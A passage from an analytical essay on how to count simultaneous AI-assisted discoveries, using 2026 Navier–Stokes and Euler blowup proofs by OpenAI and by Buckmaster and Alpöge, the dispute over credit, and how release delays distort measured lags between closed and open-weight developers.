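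These percentages describe the first open-weight developer to reach each capability, which may be a different company each time. If four equally good open-weight developers each take 16 months on average, the fastest takes four months on average, but any particular one has only a 31 percent chance of arriving within six months. So open-weight models as a group can have a short lag even if progress at each company is slow.

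The leading closed developers also seem to be three or four months apart. Google DeepMind and Anthropic each reached METR's two-hour mark about three and a half months after OpenAI. But the order is not fixed, since Anthropic was ahead on AISI's earlier range. With gaps of this size, a capability will usually count as a multiple under a six-month window but often as a singleton under a three-month one.

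### The Navier–Stokes results

The 2026 results on fluid flow show that mathematical proofs are not easier to count than benchmark scores, even though a theorem either has a proof or doesn't.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. They asked the same question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Each problem has two versions, one that allows a smooth outside force on the fluid and one with no force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and accepts a blowup with a force.

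| Result | Team | Found | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler blowup with a force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | August 15 | September 7 |
| Euler blowup without a force | OpenAI | early September | September 8 |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a force | OpenAI | September 5 | September 8 |
| Euler blowup without a force | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | by November 20 | November 20 |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | by November 20 | November 20 |

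Tristan Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic. The November results come from *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). Tao notes that both proofs relied heavily on AI and have versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

If two results count as the same discovery only when they concern the same equations under the same conditions, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the one Alpöge and Buckmaster released in November are both singletons. There is a good case for this rule. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians proved that its method cannot be extended to a fluid without an outside force. Most specialists had been working on the version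 without a force, and many regarded OpenAI's version as an unnatural detour.

If the discovery is instead defined as a solution to the prize problem, the two proofs form a doublet. Zero force is a smooth force, so a blowup without force also answers the version of the question that allows a force. Alpöge and Buckmaster would then have solved the problem about ten weeks after OpenAI announced its solution.

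Li and colleagues' definition would also count OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the August proof for the Euler equations as a doublet, since it requires only a shared idea and similar problems. Both proofs build on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who spent years constructing forces that make fluids blow up. Their method stacks infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into one that blows up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the combined force was too rough to satisfy the prize rules, and both AI-assisted teams seem to have found ways to smooth it.

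The case may also be a triplet. A group including Anima Anandkumar of Caltech used a neural network to find evidence for an Euler blowup without a force, and released it on the night that Buckmaster and Alpöge published. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the timing "sheer coincidence" and the result "completely independent", but noted that a rigorous demonstration was still missing. The group counts as a co-discoverer only if strong numerical evidence counts as a discovery.

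We also have to decide whether to count teams or AI developers. Buckmaster and Alpöge used models from several companies, including OpenAI. Their proof and OpenAI's came from separate teams, but OpenAI's models contributed to both.

### Did OpenAI get there independently?

OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), rules out full independence. The company heard a rumor on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. It then set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 100 AI agents found an Euler blowup without a force in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents over from the other prize problems, and a group of about 10,000 had a Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

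The rumor that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes was false, but it had much the same effect as a true one. "We were curious if ours could do it too", OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote, as quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. This was the "four minute mile" effect without an actual solution, since believing the problem had been solved was enough to start the search. OpenAI had another reason to try, because its new model had been in training since August 28 and was doing unusually well in mathematics. The company might have attempted the same problems a few weeks later without any rumor.

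The two sides dispute whether OpenAI also benefited from the pair's work. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He regarded OpenAI's use of a force as a red flag because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

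Public sources could have led the agents to use a force, which makes its use weaker evidence of borrowing. The official statement of the problem includes two versions with a force, and OpenAI says it assigned every version to some group of agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The drafts may still have played a part, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

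The dispute matters less for the chance model than for credit. The binomial formula assumes that one developer's success leaves the others' chances unchanged, but here news of a rival's progress prompted a company to spend millions of dollars on a problem within a day. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens its agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. A developer that can redirect so much computing power at will does not have a constant rate of success.

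OpenAI's 10,000 agents were not independent searchers and are better treated as one searcher with a very high rate. They ran on the same model and exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI passed the most useful findings from one group to another.

Other links between developers are harder to date than a rumor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers still move between the leading companies, taking what they know with them. The companies read the same papers. Some may also train models on the answers of a rival's model, a practice called distillation, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of in early 2025. A capability copied this way should not count towards the grade, but benchmark scores don't distinguish it from one developed independently.

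All of these links can make a capability that developers would reach slowly on their own look ripe for discovery. Shared methods can explain the two-day gap between the Olympiad results, but imitation is unlikely to. A gap of three or four months leaves time for both.

### Why release dates mislead

Buckmaster and Alpöge had their Euler result on August 15, three weeks before OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof, but the two sides made their public announcements 12 hours apart. If the two efforts had been unrelated, and OpenAI's average wait had been four months, the chance of it announcing within 12 hours of the pair would have been about 1 in 240. The announcements came close together because each side was reacting to the other. Tao (2026) writes that outside events forced the pair to release "far earlier than planned". They had wanted to make the AI-generated proof readable first.

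Rivalry brought that release forward, but companies more often delay releases. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as an internal one "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Anyone dating OpenAI's abilities by its public models would have missed this one. Alpöge likewise used an internal model for his proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In both cases the public learned of the ability from a proof, when no customer could yet use the model that produced it.

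Results from outside tests are also delayed. GPT-6 Astra was checking OpenAI's proof in Lean in early September, but AISI didn't publish its Zero Energy result until December 1, almost three months later.

Release delays distort the measured gaps between developers only when the delays differ, and they probably differ most between closed and open-weight models. Suppose a closed developer keeps each model internal for three months, while open-weight developers publish theirs as soon as they are ready. If the measured lag is four months, the true lag is seven. Under the constant-rate model, the chance that an open-weight developer reaches the same capability within six months then falls from 78 to 58 percent.
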